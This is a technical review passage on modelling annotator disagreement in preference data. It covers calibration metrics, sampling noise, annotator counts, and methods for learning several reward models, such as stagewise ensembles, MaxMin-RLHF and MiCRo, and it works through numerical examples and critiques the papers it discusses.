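Entropy correlation measures only whether a model is less certain where people disagree more. It is the correlation, across the dataset, between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes. The entropy of a vote, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is zero when everyone agrees and highest at an even split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance p(1 − p) instead of entropy, on data that include HelpSteer2's preferences.

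Neither correlation depends on which response people prefer. A prediction of 0.2 has the same entropy and variance as one of 0.8, so a model that got every pair exactly backwards would have a perfect correlation and an accuracy of zero. Ni and colleagues give an example in which absolute error is misleading. If the true frequencies on two items are 0.33 and 0.40, predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 have a smaller absolute error than predictions of 0.15 and 0.40, but only the second set correctly shows which item people disagree about more. They therefore report both absolute error and correlation, which seems right, though for pairwise calibration the correlation can only supplement the error.

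### What siding with the majority costs

Take four pairs on which the majority's shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. A deterministic reward does best by siding with the majority every time, and on the even pair it can pick either response. If m is the majority's share, the squared error is (1 − m)², so the average is

(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0) / 4 = 0.09375

The single-reward floor is the lowest calibration error that any deterministic reward could reach on these pairs. Halpern and colleagues write it as a sum over pairs, but it must be averaged over them to be comparable with a mean squared error.

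Now take a model that has learned nothing and always predicts 1/2. Its squared error on each pair is (m − 1/2)², and the average is

(0 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.09375

The two errors are equal because the average majority share is exactly 0.75. For any single pair,

(m − 1/2)² − (1 − m)² = (m² − m + 1/4) − (1 − 2m + m²) = m − 3/4

Subtracting the single-reward floor from the error of always predicting 1/2 gives, on average over a dataset, the mean majority share minus 0.75. If the mean majority share is below 75%, always predicting 1/2 therefore has a lower average error than any deterministic reward, even though it requires no training or data and doesn't involve reading the responses.

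The table adds two predictors for the same four pairs. One always gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.75, and the other predicts the exact shares. The accuracy column covers the three pairs that have a majority.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Absolute error | Calibration error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vote for the majority's choice | 100% | 0.25 | 0.094 | Infinite |
| Always 1/2 | 50%, by coin toss | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.24 |
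| Always 0.75 for the majority's choice | 100% | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| Exact shares | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four predictors are equally accurate, but their calibration errors range from zero to the single-reward floor. Predicting 0.75 for the majority's preferred response on every pair removes two thirds of the deterministic reward's error, even though it doesn't distinguish contested pairs from clear ones. This prediction requires only the majority's preference, which is all that a good deterministic reward indicates. We would therefore want to see an ensemble outperform a single reward with lowered confidence before crediting it with modelling disagreement.

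The floor is therefore easy to beat on datasets with narrow majorities, and two of the four datasets that Halpern and colleagues use have reported mean majority shares below 75%. Predicting 1/2 is hard to beat when researchers select contested items. Ni and colleagues built test sets from items on which the minority's share was between a third and a half, to test whether models detect opposing views. On these items, a constant prediction of 1/2 is off by at most 17 percentage points.

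### The error that remains for a perfect model

So far p has been the share of a whole population. A test set instead contains v, the share among the n people who judged the pair, so even a perfect model's prediction of p would differ from v. If the votes are independent, each has a variance of p(1 − p), and their average has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The sampling noise is this second variance averaged over all pairs. For an evenly split population and four annotators, it is 0.25/4 = 0.0625.

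Halpern and colleagues prove that sampling noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected score. The proof takes one line of algebra:

(q − v)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − v) + (p − v)²

The observed share v equals p on average, so the middle term averages to zero. This leaves the true calibration error plus the sampling noise, and the noise doesn't depend on q. The same argument works for a probabilistic reward or any other prediction, provided the model wasn't trained on the votes used to test it.

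A developer can therefore compare models fairly with four votes per pair, given enough pairs. But the score doesn't show how good the better model is. Suppose the shares 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 describe whole populations, and four people judge each pair. The sampling noise is then

(0.0625 + 0.0469 + 0.0469 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.039

Because of noise in the votes, even a perfect model has an expected score of 0.039, almost a third of the 0.133 expected from a model that always predicts 1/2. In Li and colleagues' test, which had ten votes per prompt, noise can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076 error, so at least about two thirds of the error comes from the model's predictions.

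The noise can be estimated from the votes if at least two people judged each pair. On average, v(1 − v) equals p(1 − p) multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so v(1 − v)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/n. With four annotators, this estimate is 0.083 for a 2–2 vote, 0.0625 for a 3–1 vote and zero for a unanimous vote. Subtracting the average estimate from a model's score estimates the model's true calibration error. The result can be negative on a small test set, but a clearly negative value on a large one suggests that the model had access to the test votes.

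PersonalLLM's votes come from ten reward models. These votes have sampling noise if the models represent a wider population of possible users, but not if they are treated as the entire population.

Baan and colleagues measured how well near-perfect predictions would realistically score. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, treated the shares among those 20 as predictions, and scored them against all 100. RoBERTa's errors were far larger, with or without temperature scaling.

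Sampling also lowers the floor, because the floor is computed by picking whichever response won the observed vote, which can't be known in advance. Suppose that people are evenly split about every pair, and four of them judge each one. Chance alone then produces majorities, as with the coin tosses earlier, and the floor computed from those votes is 0.125. A deterministic reward whose predictions are fixed before the votes are collected has an expected error of 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. Predicting 1/2 for every pair has an expected error of 0.0625, all of it from sampling noise. The floor is therefore lower than the error any deterministic reward would achieve on new votes, so an ensemble that fails to beat the floor may still be better than every deterministic reward.

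Unlike squared error, absolute error can favour a wrong prediction when the target is a sample of votes. Baan and colleagues call total variation a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest prediction gets the best expected score. This holds when the target is the population's true share. When the target is a sample, the best prediction is the median of the shares that the sample might show, which can be far from the true share. If 90% of people prefer A and four of them vote, the vote is unanimous about 66% of the time, so the median is 1. Predicting 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the correct prediction of 0.9. At a true share of 60%, the median is a 2–2 vote, so absolute error favours a prediction of 0.5. With a single vote per pair, it always favours predicting a share of 1 for the majority's choice. A comparison between deterministic and probabilistic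 rewards that used absolute error on small panels would be biased, and the direction of the bias would vary from pair to pair.

### How many annotators are enough?

Small panels harm entropy correlation most. Four votes can produce only three different entropies, for splits of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2, so the observed ranking of pairs by disagreement is crude whichever model is tested. Kohli found that in ChaosNLI, the entropy among three annotators has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy among all 100. The correlation rises to 0.74 with ten annotators and 0.85 with twenty.

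Kohli's main question was how many annotators a model needs to learn from. He split the 3,113 ChaosNLI items into 2,179 for training and 467 each for validation and testing. He then trained DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on the vote shares of randomly drawn panels of 3 to 100 annotators per item. For each panel size he ran five versions of the model on five different draws. Every test used the votes of all 100 annotators. Training on full vote shares gave better results than training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each panel size achieved. The right-hand columns come from a smaller repeat of the experiment on DICES, a set of 990 conversations, each rated as safe or unsafe by at least 58 people.

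| Annotators per item | ChaosNLI, KL | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES, KL | DICES, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the size of the largest group, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller groups. That argument should be weaker with two options, since the majority's share then fixes the minority's. Yet on DICES, which has two options, the gap is almost as large at three annotators. He did not plot the same curve for squared error, the criterion that matters for pairwise calibration. The figures also slightly overstate how well small panels perform, because the votes of all 100 people determined when training stopped.

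The results suggest that a model trained on preference datasets with about four voters per pair might learn most of what it can about vote shares, but considerably less about which pairs divide people. Other work finds that evaluation needs more annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation among annotators improve little beyond 20 annotators per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters for a reliable comparison by mean absolute error on DICES rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation tracked how each rater behaved across items.

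Kohli also tested whether the votes are needed at all. Label smoothing takes the same share of probability from the majority's choice on every item and spreads it equally over all the options, which makes a model less confident without using the vote shares. Smoothing cut the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while training on the real vote shares cut it to 0.136. Entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 with every amount of smoothing, about where it was with majority labels, and reached 0.64 with vote shares. In the decomposition, smoothing improved reliability from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution at 0.16. A model can learn from smoothing to be less confident in general, but it needs the votes to learn which items to be less confident about.

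Ranking the models by ECE would have reversed the result. The model trained on majority labels had the lowest ECE, 0.036, and the one trained on vote shares had 0.098.

Singh and colleagues compared majority labels with soft labels on ChaosNLI and two other datasets, one with about seven people's politeness ratings for each of 3,700 texts and one with about 50 people's classifications of each of 1,103 images. They kept a pretrained model's internal representations fixed and trained only a small network on top, ten times for each kind of label.

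| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 119% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 24% |
| Images | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 40% |

The benefit is consistent but more modest than the paper's headline figures suggest. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the reduction for the images alone, and the three reductions average about 20%. The 61% average gain in entropy correlation is correct but comes mostly from ChaosNLI, where the correlation rose from a very low 0.13 to 0.28. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

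Both studies took their majority labels from the same votes as their soft labels. If they had compared new soft labels with older single labels, they would have counted any corrections to the old labels as a benefit of soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had people relabel images of handwritten digits, and the new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of ordinary digits and 33% of deliberately ambiguous ones.

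Neither study shows whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes per pair or on more pairs. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose best model was trained on 50,000 prompts with one vote each and had a lower squared error than one trained on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each (0.076 against 0.097). The two models also used different training methods, so the number of prompts may not explain the difference. Single votes make a poor test set, even if they are enough for training. The sampling noise is p(1 − p), as much as 0.25 per pair, and it cannot be estimated and subtracted with only one vote on each pair.

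## How are several reward models learned from labels that disagree?

The calibration error measures how good an ensemble is, so a developer could in principle train all the reward components and their weights together to minimize it. Halpern and colleagues judge that this joint search would take too much computation, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard in any case. They instead build the ensemble one component at a time, using an established statistical technique called forward stagewise additive modelling. Each new component corrects the errors of the earlier ones, which stay unchanged.

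Every component starts from the same fine-tuned language model, with a new reward head in place of the layer that predicts tokens. Write p for the observed share of annotators who prefer the first-listed response, q for the ensemble's prediction of that share, and s for the sigmoid of the new component's score gap. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train the first component on the soft labels by minimising (p − s)².
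2. Let each component cast a whole vote on every pair, compute q, and subtract it from p. The difference is the residual, e = p − q.
3. Train a new component by minimising (e − s)².
4. Keep all the components fixed and choose all the weights again, so that they minimise the squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, or until the error on held-out validation data stops falling.

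Step 4 takes little compute, because with fixed components the prediction is a weighted sum of zeros and ones. Step 3 takes most of the compute. It requires one training run per component, so eight components take about eight times as long as one.

### The necklace pair in two rounds

Three of four annotators preferred the detailed answer A, so p = 0.75. Suppose the first component fits this perfectly, with a score gap of 1.10 and a sigmoid of 0.75. The ensemble still counts this as a whole vote for A, so q = 1 and the residual is −0.25. The second component is there to correct this residual, which comes from treating the first component's output as a vote, since its predicted probability was already correct.

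The second component is trained to minimise (−0.25 − s)². Because s is a sigmoid, it can't be negative, so training pushes it towards zero by moving B's score further above A's. On this pair alone, the best weights are 0.75 for the first component and 0.25 for the second, which bring the ensemble's prediction to 0.75 and the residual to zero.

A real ensemble has one set of weights for the whole dataset. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, two components can predict only 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, depending on which components rank A higher. The second component therefore has to learn on which pairs to differ from the first, because if it differed on all of them, every pair would get the same 75–25 split.

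### A problem with the order of the responses

If the training file lists B first instead, the votes are the same, but p is now the share who prefer B, 0.25. The first component still scores A higher, so q = 0 and the residual is +0.25. The second component can match this exactly with s = 0.25, where s is now the sigmoid of B's score minus A's. Because s is below 0.5, the second component also votes for A, and the error stays at 0.0625 whatever the weights.

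The two results differ because swapping the responses turns e into −e but turns s into 1 − s. The first round avoids this problem because the swap turns p into 1 − p, so both sides of the subtraction change together. From the second round on, s is above one half only when e is above one half. For any residual between −0.5 and 0.5, the loss therefore favours the response listed second in the file, regardless of which one the annotators preferred.

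The effect on a whole dataset depends on how the file orders its pairs. For example, if the majority's shares on four pairs are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and the first component always sides with the majority, the single-reward floor is 0.065. The table shows the result of the second round if the new component can learn any pattern of votes. These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

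| Order in the training data | Votes of the second component | Best weights | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice always first | Against the majority on all four pairs | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Majority's choice always second | With the majority on all four pairs | Any | 0.065 |
| Both orders equally often | Against the majority on the three contested pairs | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.012 |

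When the majority's choice always comes first, the second component reverses the first component's preference on every pair, even where the vote is unanimous. The ensemble then predicts a probability of 0.8 for the majority's choice on every pair. A single reward model with uniformly lowered confidence would do the same, so the second component has learned nothing about which pairs divide people.

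Listing each pair in both orders removes the problem. The average loss over the two orders is

½[(e − s)² + (−e − (1 − s))²] = (s − ½ − e)² + ¼

which is smallest at s = ½ + e. For the necklace pair with A first, that is 0.25, so the second component prefers B, as it should. Subtracting one half from the sigmoid in step 3 gives the same target without any duplicated data. This corrected loss also suits components that cast whole votes, because it rewards a vote for A where the ensemble has given A too little weight, a vote for B where it has given A too much, and counts large residuals more heavily. On a pair with no residual it has no preference, so the last row of the table assumes that the second component happens to get the unanimous pair right. If it got that pair wrong, the error would be 0.025 again.

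In Halpern and colleagues' formal set-up, the same language model writes both responses independently, so either order is equally likely and the problem cancels out on average. But stored datasets already have an order, and the preprint gives no rule for the order used in training. It puts the majority's choice first in a histogram of the votes, but only for convenience. A falling error would not show that training avoided the problem, because the mirror-image component in the first row of the table also reduces the error. Randomising the order or correcting the loss would avoid the problem in a repeat of the experiment.

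The preprint also makes two smaller errors. It says that residuals sometimes exceed 1, which can't happen when p and q both lie between 0 and 1. It also suggests that cross-entropy could replace squared error in the same construction, but that would require a different target. With a target of −0.25, the cross-entropy is 0.25 log s − 1.25 log(1 − s), which falls without limit as s approaches zero.

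### The whole network or only the reward head?

The preprint gives two accounts of which parameters each round trains. According to the main text, each round trains only the new reward head and keeps every other parameter frozen, but according to the appendix, it trains all the parameters, "including both the base transformer and the final linear reward head".

If only the head changes, all the components share one network and each adds a single layer of weights, whereas if everything changes, an ensemble of eight means storing and running eight separate models of eight billion parameters each. A frozen network also gives every component the same features for each response, so a component can express a minority's preference only if some weighted sum of those features tracks it. Reversing the sign of every weight in the first component's head negates all of its scores, so a frozen network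 makes the failure in the table's first row especially easy to reach.

The appendix is probably the accurate account. It describes one pass through the data in batches of up to 512 comparisons, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. Those rates are normal for adjusting a whole pretrained network but unusually low for a new linear layer. Halpern and colleagues' theorem on how well an ensemble generalises to new pairs uses linear heads on a fixed network as its worked example. If the appendix is right, that example doesn't describe the trained models.

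### Sorting annotators into groups

The stagewise procedure needs several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them. It therefore works on anonymous data, but it ignores the useful information in an annotator's other choices. If the annotator who wanted the short necklace answer also chose short answers on twenty other prompts, those choices should be grouped together.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use that clue. Their method needs an identifier for each annotator and a number of groups fixed in advance, but it doesn't need several people to judge the same pair. It begins with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps, in a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

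- For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a group's reward model gives to all of that person's choices. Assign the person to the group with the highest product.
- Retrain each group's reward model on the choices of the people now assigned to it, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Many choices from one person make it clear which reward model fits that person best. If each of ten choices is twice as probable under one reward model as under another, the product of their probabilities is 2^10, or 1,024, times as large under the first. With only one choice per person, the assignment would rest on a factor of two, and the groups would mostly reflect chance.

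Chakraborty and colleagues use these reward models to train a single policy that maximises the expected reward of whichever group is worst off, following the egalitarian rule from social choice theory. At each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour. A group with 5% of the annotators counts as much as one with 50%, because the aim is fairness between groups rather than matching preference frequencies. The reward models could instead form an ensemble, with each group weighted by its share of the annotators.

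Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores within each group. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves those differences unchanged but can change which group appears worst off, so the algorithm needs another way to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the use of several rewards with a theorem about how badly a single reward serves a group. It compares two policies, one trained on the pooled reward and one trained on the group's own reward. The alignment gap is the difference between their results when the group's own reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, does the scoring. The theorem gives a minimum for this gap:

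alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] · δ(1 − η) / D²

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, β is the strength of the penalty, and L is a constant from the proof. D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors that describe responses, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. δ measures how distinctive the group is, using the total variation distance between groups' preference probabilities. It is positive when this group is further from some reference group than any other group is.

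The theorem assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features, that data are unlimited, and that each group's choices exactly follow a Bradley-Terry model with its own reward, as do the pooled choices. The assumption about pooled choices is strong, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry groups doesn't generally follow a Bradley-Terry model when people compare three or more responses.

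A two-group example shows where δ(1 − η) comes from. Suppose one group supplies 75% of the feedback on the necklaces and prefers A with a probability of 0.9, while the other supplies 25% and prefers A with a probability of 0.3. The pooled frequency is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

The two groups' preference frequencies are 0.6 apart. The pooled frequency differs from the minority's by 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and from the majority's by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the smaller group has the larger mismatch. Yet a single reward model with a reward gap of 1.10 reproduces the pooled frequency and has no calibration error. The theorem allows one reward model to match every pooled preference frequency, so it doesn't show that calibration needs several.

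If two groups have different best policies, any single policy must fall short for at least one of them, whether it was trained on one reward or several. This includes the policy that MaxMin-RLHF produces. Using several rewards can spread the shortfall more evenly between the groups, but removing it requires more than one policy.

The printed bound also appears stronger than its proof sketch supports. The sketch bounds the gap by the square of the difference between rewards, and an earlier lemma gives δ(1 − η)/(4D) as the minimum difference between their parameters. Squaring that minimum gives a factor of δ²(1 − η)², where the theorem has δ(1 − η). With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the squared factor is a twentieth of the printed one. The direction of the result doesn't change, but the guaranteed harm becomes much smaller when groups differ only slightly.

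### How well did grouping work?

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the preferences and favoured positive reviews, while a minority supplied the other 20% and favoured short ones. Training on one pooled reward made the reviews positive but left them long. MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. This is a fairly easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas the necklace answer can't be both detailed and brief.

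A larger experiment used the seven-billion-parameter language model Tulu2-7B and three datasets that each contained two groups. GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following a written preference for each group. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all 60 training users correctly. This is encouraging, but simulated users who follow one written instruction throughout are much easier to sort than people with varied tastes.

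Chakraborty and colleagues tested a single reward by varying the ratio of the two groups in the training data. The table shows the results for the first dataset. Accuracy is the share of a group's choices that the single reward predicted correctly. The win rate is the share of 50 instructions on which GPT-4, judging by a group's preference, chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's.

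| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The minority's accuracy falls from 70% to 42% as its share shrinks, which is strong evidence that a pooled reward follows the larger group. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that total accuracy falls from 68.6% to 56.8%, but their total weights both groups equally, whatever their share of the training data. Weighting the 10:1 result by the groups' actual sizes gives (10 × 71.6 + 42.0) / 11, or about 69%. Accuracy for the whole population therefore barely changes, because the minority is small.

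The advantage of MaxMin-RLHF is harder to judge. Its reward models appear to have been trained on the evenly mixed data, so it should be compared with the single reward model trained at 1:1. By that comparison, group B's win rate is 8 percentage points higher on the first dataset, 2 higher on the second and 3 higher on the third, while group A gains between 1 and 2 points. With only 50 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points from chance alone. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, which suggests a real but modest gain. The gaps in the 10:1 rows are much larger, but they combine the effects of the method and the data.

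The two outcomes are accuracy within each group and each group's satisfaction with a policy. Neither measures how closely the weighted reward models match the share of people who prefer a response.

### People between groups

Sorting people into groups forces someone with mixed tastes into one of them. If the data identify each annotator, a developer can instead learn a few prototypes that everyone shares, and score a response for each person as a weighted average of the prototypes' scores, with weights that differ by person. People with few recorded choices then benefit from what the model has learned from other people's choices.

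Suppose one prototype scores A above B by 2 points and another scores B above A by 1. A person who gives the first prototype a weight of w has a score gap of

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

and so prefers A when w is above one third. Across many responses, two prototypes can generate a whole range of orderings as w varies, where two deterministic components give only two.

To recover a preference frequency from such a model, we have to count people's votes. Suppose three annotators have w = 0.4 and a fourth has w = 0. Three of the four prefer A, so the correct frequency is 0.75. Averaging their weights first gives w = 0.3 and a gap of −0.1, so the blended reward ranks B higher. Blending the prototypes into one average reward can therefore reverse the majority's preference, even when the model describes every individual correctly.

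### Weights that depend on the prompt

Most preference datasets have neither several votes per pair nor a record of who voted. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, try to learn several rewards from this minimal data, one choice per pair. They assume that each choice comes from one of K hidden groups, where the developer chooses K, and that the mix of groups varies with the prompt. The predicted probability that someone prefers A is

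q = Σ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B))

A small network reads the prompt x and sets the weights wₖ(x). Training raises the probability of the recorded choices, and an added term favours equal weights so that no single reward dominates. Prompt-dependent weights make sense if, for instance, people split into different groups over medical advice than over jokes. The stagewise ensemble uses the same weights for all prompts, so it can represent such a difference only through its components' votes.

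Because the components here contribute probabilities, training can't tell from a single pair whether they disagree. Suppose two equally weighted components give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The mixture predicts 0.75, as it would if both components gave 0.75. The loss on this pair is the same in both cases, so the votes on it don't favour components that disagree. Any useful difference between the components has to come from patterns across many prompts. If a developer treated the 0.9 and 0.6 components as deterministic rewards, both would vote for A and the ensemble would predict 1. A mixture can therefore match vote frequencies perfectly when its components are read as probabilities, but fail to be pairwise calibrated when they are treated as deterministic rewards.

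Shen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss of any single Bradley-Terry reward, on the assumption that every group has a probability of at least ρ on every prompt:

loss ≥ 2ρK · (variance of the groups' average probabilities) + H

The variance is averaged over prompts, and H is an entropy that depends on the prompts, the groups and the model that writes the responses. The paper calls the resulting error irreducible. If H is the uncertainty that remains once the annotator's group is known, the necklace example shows where this error comes from. For groups at 0.9 and 0.6, H is 0.499, the variance is 0.0225, ρ is 0.5 and K is 2, so the bound is 0.045 + 0.499 = 0.544. A single reward that predicts 0.75 has a loss of 0.562, which is consistent with the theorem. But the two-component mixture makes the same prediction and has the same loss. The extra loss comes from not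 knowing the annotator's group, and adding components doesn't supply that information.

The variance term can be zero even when the groups disagree sharply, a weakness related to the order problem in the stagewise procedure. The term averages each group's preference probability over pairs of responses drawn from the same model. If the draws are independent and the labels don't fix the order, each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. Every group's average is then exactly one half, so the variance is zero.

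In a second stage of training, Shen and colleagues supply some of the missing information by giving the weighting network extra context, such as a user's instructions or demographic details, along with a limited number of choices made in that context. The Hedge algorithm, which shifts weight towards the components that predict best, multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the observed choice, raised to the power 1/τ, and rescales the weights to sum to one. A lower temperature τ makes each choice count more. The network then learns to output the new weights when given similar context.

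If a user picks the short answer B and τ = 1, the weights of the two components move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8, because the components had given B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The predicted probability that this user prefers A falls from 0.75 to 0.66. This is a sensible adjustment for the individual, but the prediction no longer matches the population's frequency, which is still 0.75. A developer who wants to predict both needs to keep the population's weights separate from each user's.

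The training data also aren't a record of disagreement between people. *MiCRo* uses three sources, one of which is HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each response on several qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Shen and colleagues converted the ratings for each quality into a separate set of choices, treating the higher-rated response as the winner and dropping ties. They also removed from the training set every pair on which all the qualities agreed. This left 23,500 training examples from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR, a dataset with similar ratings. They report that the mixture beats their baselines on benchmarks covering several qualities, and that with added context it performs as well as methods that receive full supervision.

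Those results concern whether the components can separate qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A response can be more correct but too long, and the data will then contain opposite choices even if every annotator would have made the same overall judgment. Removing the unanimous pairs makes disagreement look even more common. A mixture that fitted these choices perfectly would reproduce the share of qualities on which a response is better, which can be very different from the share of people who prefer it.

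## How many reward components are enough, and can extreme ones be left out?

The stagewise procedure can stop after any number of reward components, while MaxMin-RLHF and MiCRo require the number to be chosen in advance. An ensemble with one reward for every annotator would match every preference frequency by definition, but a developer would have to train and store a model for each annotator. Halpern and colleagues also favor small ensembles because they worry that tailoring a policy to every taste would create echo chambers.

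### A random panel of annotators

Suppose that each annotator has a definite preference on every pair, and that some reward model reproduces all of that person's choices. Pick k annotators at random, allowing repeats, and form an ensemble from their rewards with a weight of 1/k each. Halpern and colleagues bound its calibration error as follows:

1. On a pair where a share p of people prefer A, each sampled reward votes for A with probability p. The ensemble's prediction q is the average of k such votes, so its expected value is p.
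2. As with the sampling noise from a panel of k voters, the variance of q is p(1 − p)/k. Since q equals p on average, this variance is also the expected squared error on the pair.
3. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. The expected error is therefore at most 1/(4k) on any pair, and so at most 1/(4k) on average over all prompts and pairs.
4. The possible panels can't all be worse than their own average, so at least one has a calibration error of 1/(4k) or less.

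Five components therefore suffice for an error of 0.05, and 25 for an error of 0.01, whatever the number of prompts, responses or annotators.

The proof shows that a good small ensemble exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to find one. They see only an annotator's choices on some pairs, not the whole reward, and the stagewise procedure may need many more components or never reach the same error. The bound also depends on annotators being consistent. In the cycle with frequencies of 0.7, every ensemble has an error of at least 1/900, so the bound fails there once k exceeds 225.

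A random panel is also an inefficient way to improve on a single reward. If a majority share m prefers one response, the panel's expected error is m(1 − m)/k, while a deterministic reward that matches the majority preference has an error of (1 − m)². The panel has the lower error only when k exceeds m/(1 − m). A panel of three ties with the single reward on the necklace pair, and with a 90% majority, the panel needs more than nine members to do better.

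A well-chosen ensemble can be much smaller. Three components with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can predict 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which covers every possible split of four votes. They would reproduce a four-annotator dataset exactly if they could cast any pattern of votes and no prompt's pairs formed a closed loop. Most of MultiPref's prompts have no such loop. The difficulty there is training components that cast the right votes on new prompts, rather than fitting enough viewpoints into a small ensemble.

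### Why an exact match is hard to compute

If some mixture of rankings produces the pairwise preference frequencies for a prompt with m responses, Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets guarantees that m(m − 1)/2 + 1 components are enough to match them exactly. Eight responses therefore need at most 29 components. However, finding the components is NP-hard, even when the developer knows every frequency exactly.

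Halpern and colleagues prove this using the minimum feedback arc set problem, which has been known to be NP-hard since the 1970s. The task is to order a set of items connected by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A should come before B, so that the order breaks as few arrows as possible. With arrows from A to B, B to C and C to A, every order breaks at least one.

The argument shows that a fast method for perfect calibration would also solve this problem:

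1. Write each ranking as a list of zeros and ones, one for each pair of items. The number of arrows it breaks is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant. A mixture of rankings therefore breaks the weighted average of what its members break, which can't be lower than the number for its best member. The minimum over all mixtures is the minimum over single rankings.
2. Suppose a fast algorithm could find a perfectly calibrated ensemble whenever one existed. Running it on any set of frequencies and checking its output would reveal whether those frequencies belong to the linear ordering polytope.
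3. A theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver turns a fast membership test for a convex set such as this one into a fast way of minimising any weighted sum over the set, to any chosen accuracy.
4. The smallest number of broken arrows is a whole number, so an approximation that is off by less than one half gives the exact answer after rounding.

In the three-arrow example, a mixture breaks 3 − [p(A over B) + p(B over C) + p(C over A)] arrows on average. This average must be at least 1, which is equivalent to the earlier rule that the three frequencies add up to at most 2.

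The hardness result concerns exact matches as the number of responses grows, so it has little bearing on the datasets in use. A PersonalLLM prompt has eight responses, which can be ranked in 40,320 ways, few enough for an ordinary linear program to find a weight for each ranking.

An approximate match can be computed efficiently for long lists too. *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a mixture of rankings whose average error over the pairs is close to the lowest possible. A more practical version starts with one ranking and finds the best weights for the rankings it has. It then searches for another ranking that would reduce the error, and repeats both steps until it finds none. This resembles the stagewise procedure, except that each round adds a ranking of a fixed list instead of a neural network that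 must also work on unseen prompts.

On the data that Almanza and colleagues tested, the average error never exceeded about 0.001, and ten rankings were enough for a good approximation. Their method limits the average error but doesn't extend to the error on the worst pair. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to choices among more than two options, which would suit annotators who pick the best of, say, four responses.

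### When is a component an outlier?

A perfectly calibrated ensemble can still contain a component whose choices most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score, Φ, which is the probability that a component and a randomly chosen annotator make different choices on a randomly chosen pair. If 75% of annotators prefer A in a given pair, the probability of disagreement on that pair is 0.25 for a component that chooses A and 0.75 for one that chooses B, and Φ is the average of these probabilities over all pairs. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the same idea using the Kemeny score, a measure from voting theory that counts a ranking's disagreements with the voters.

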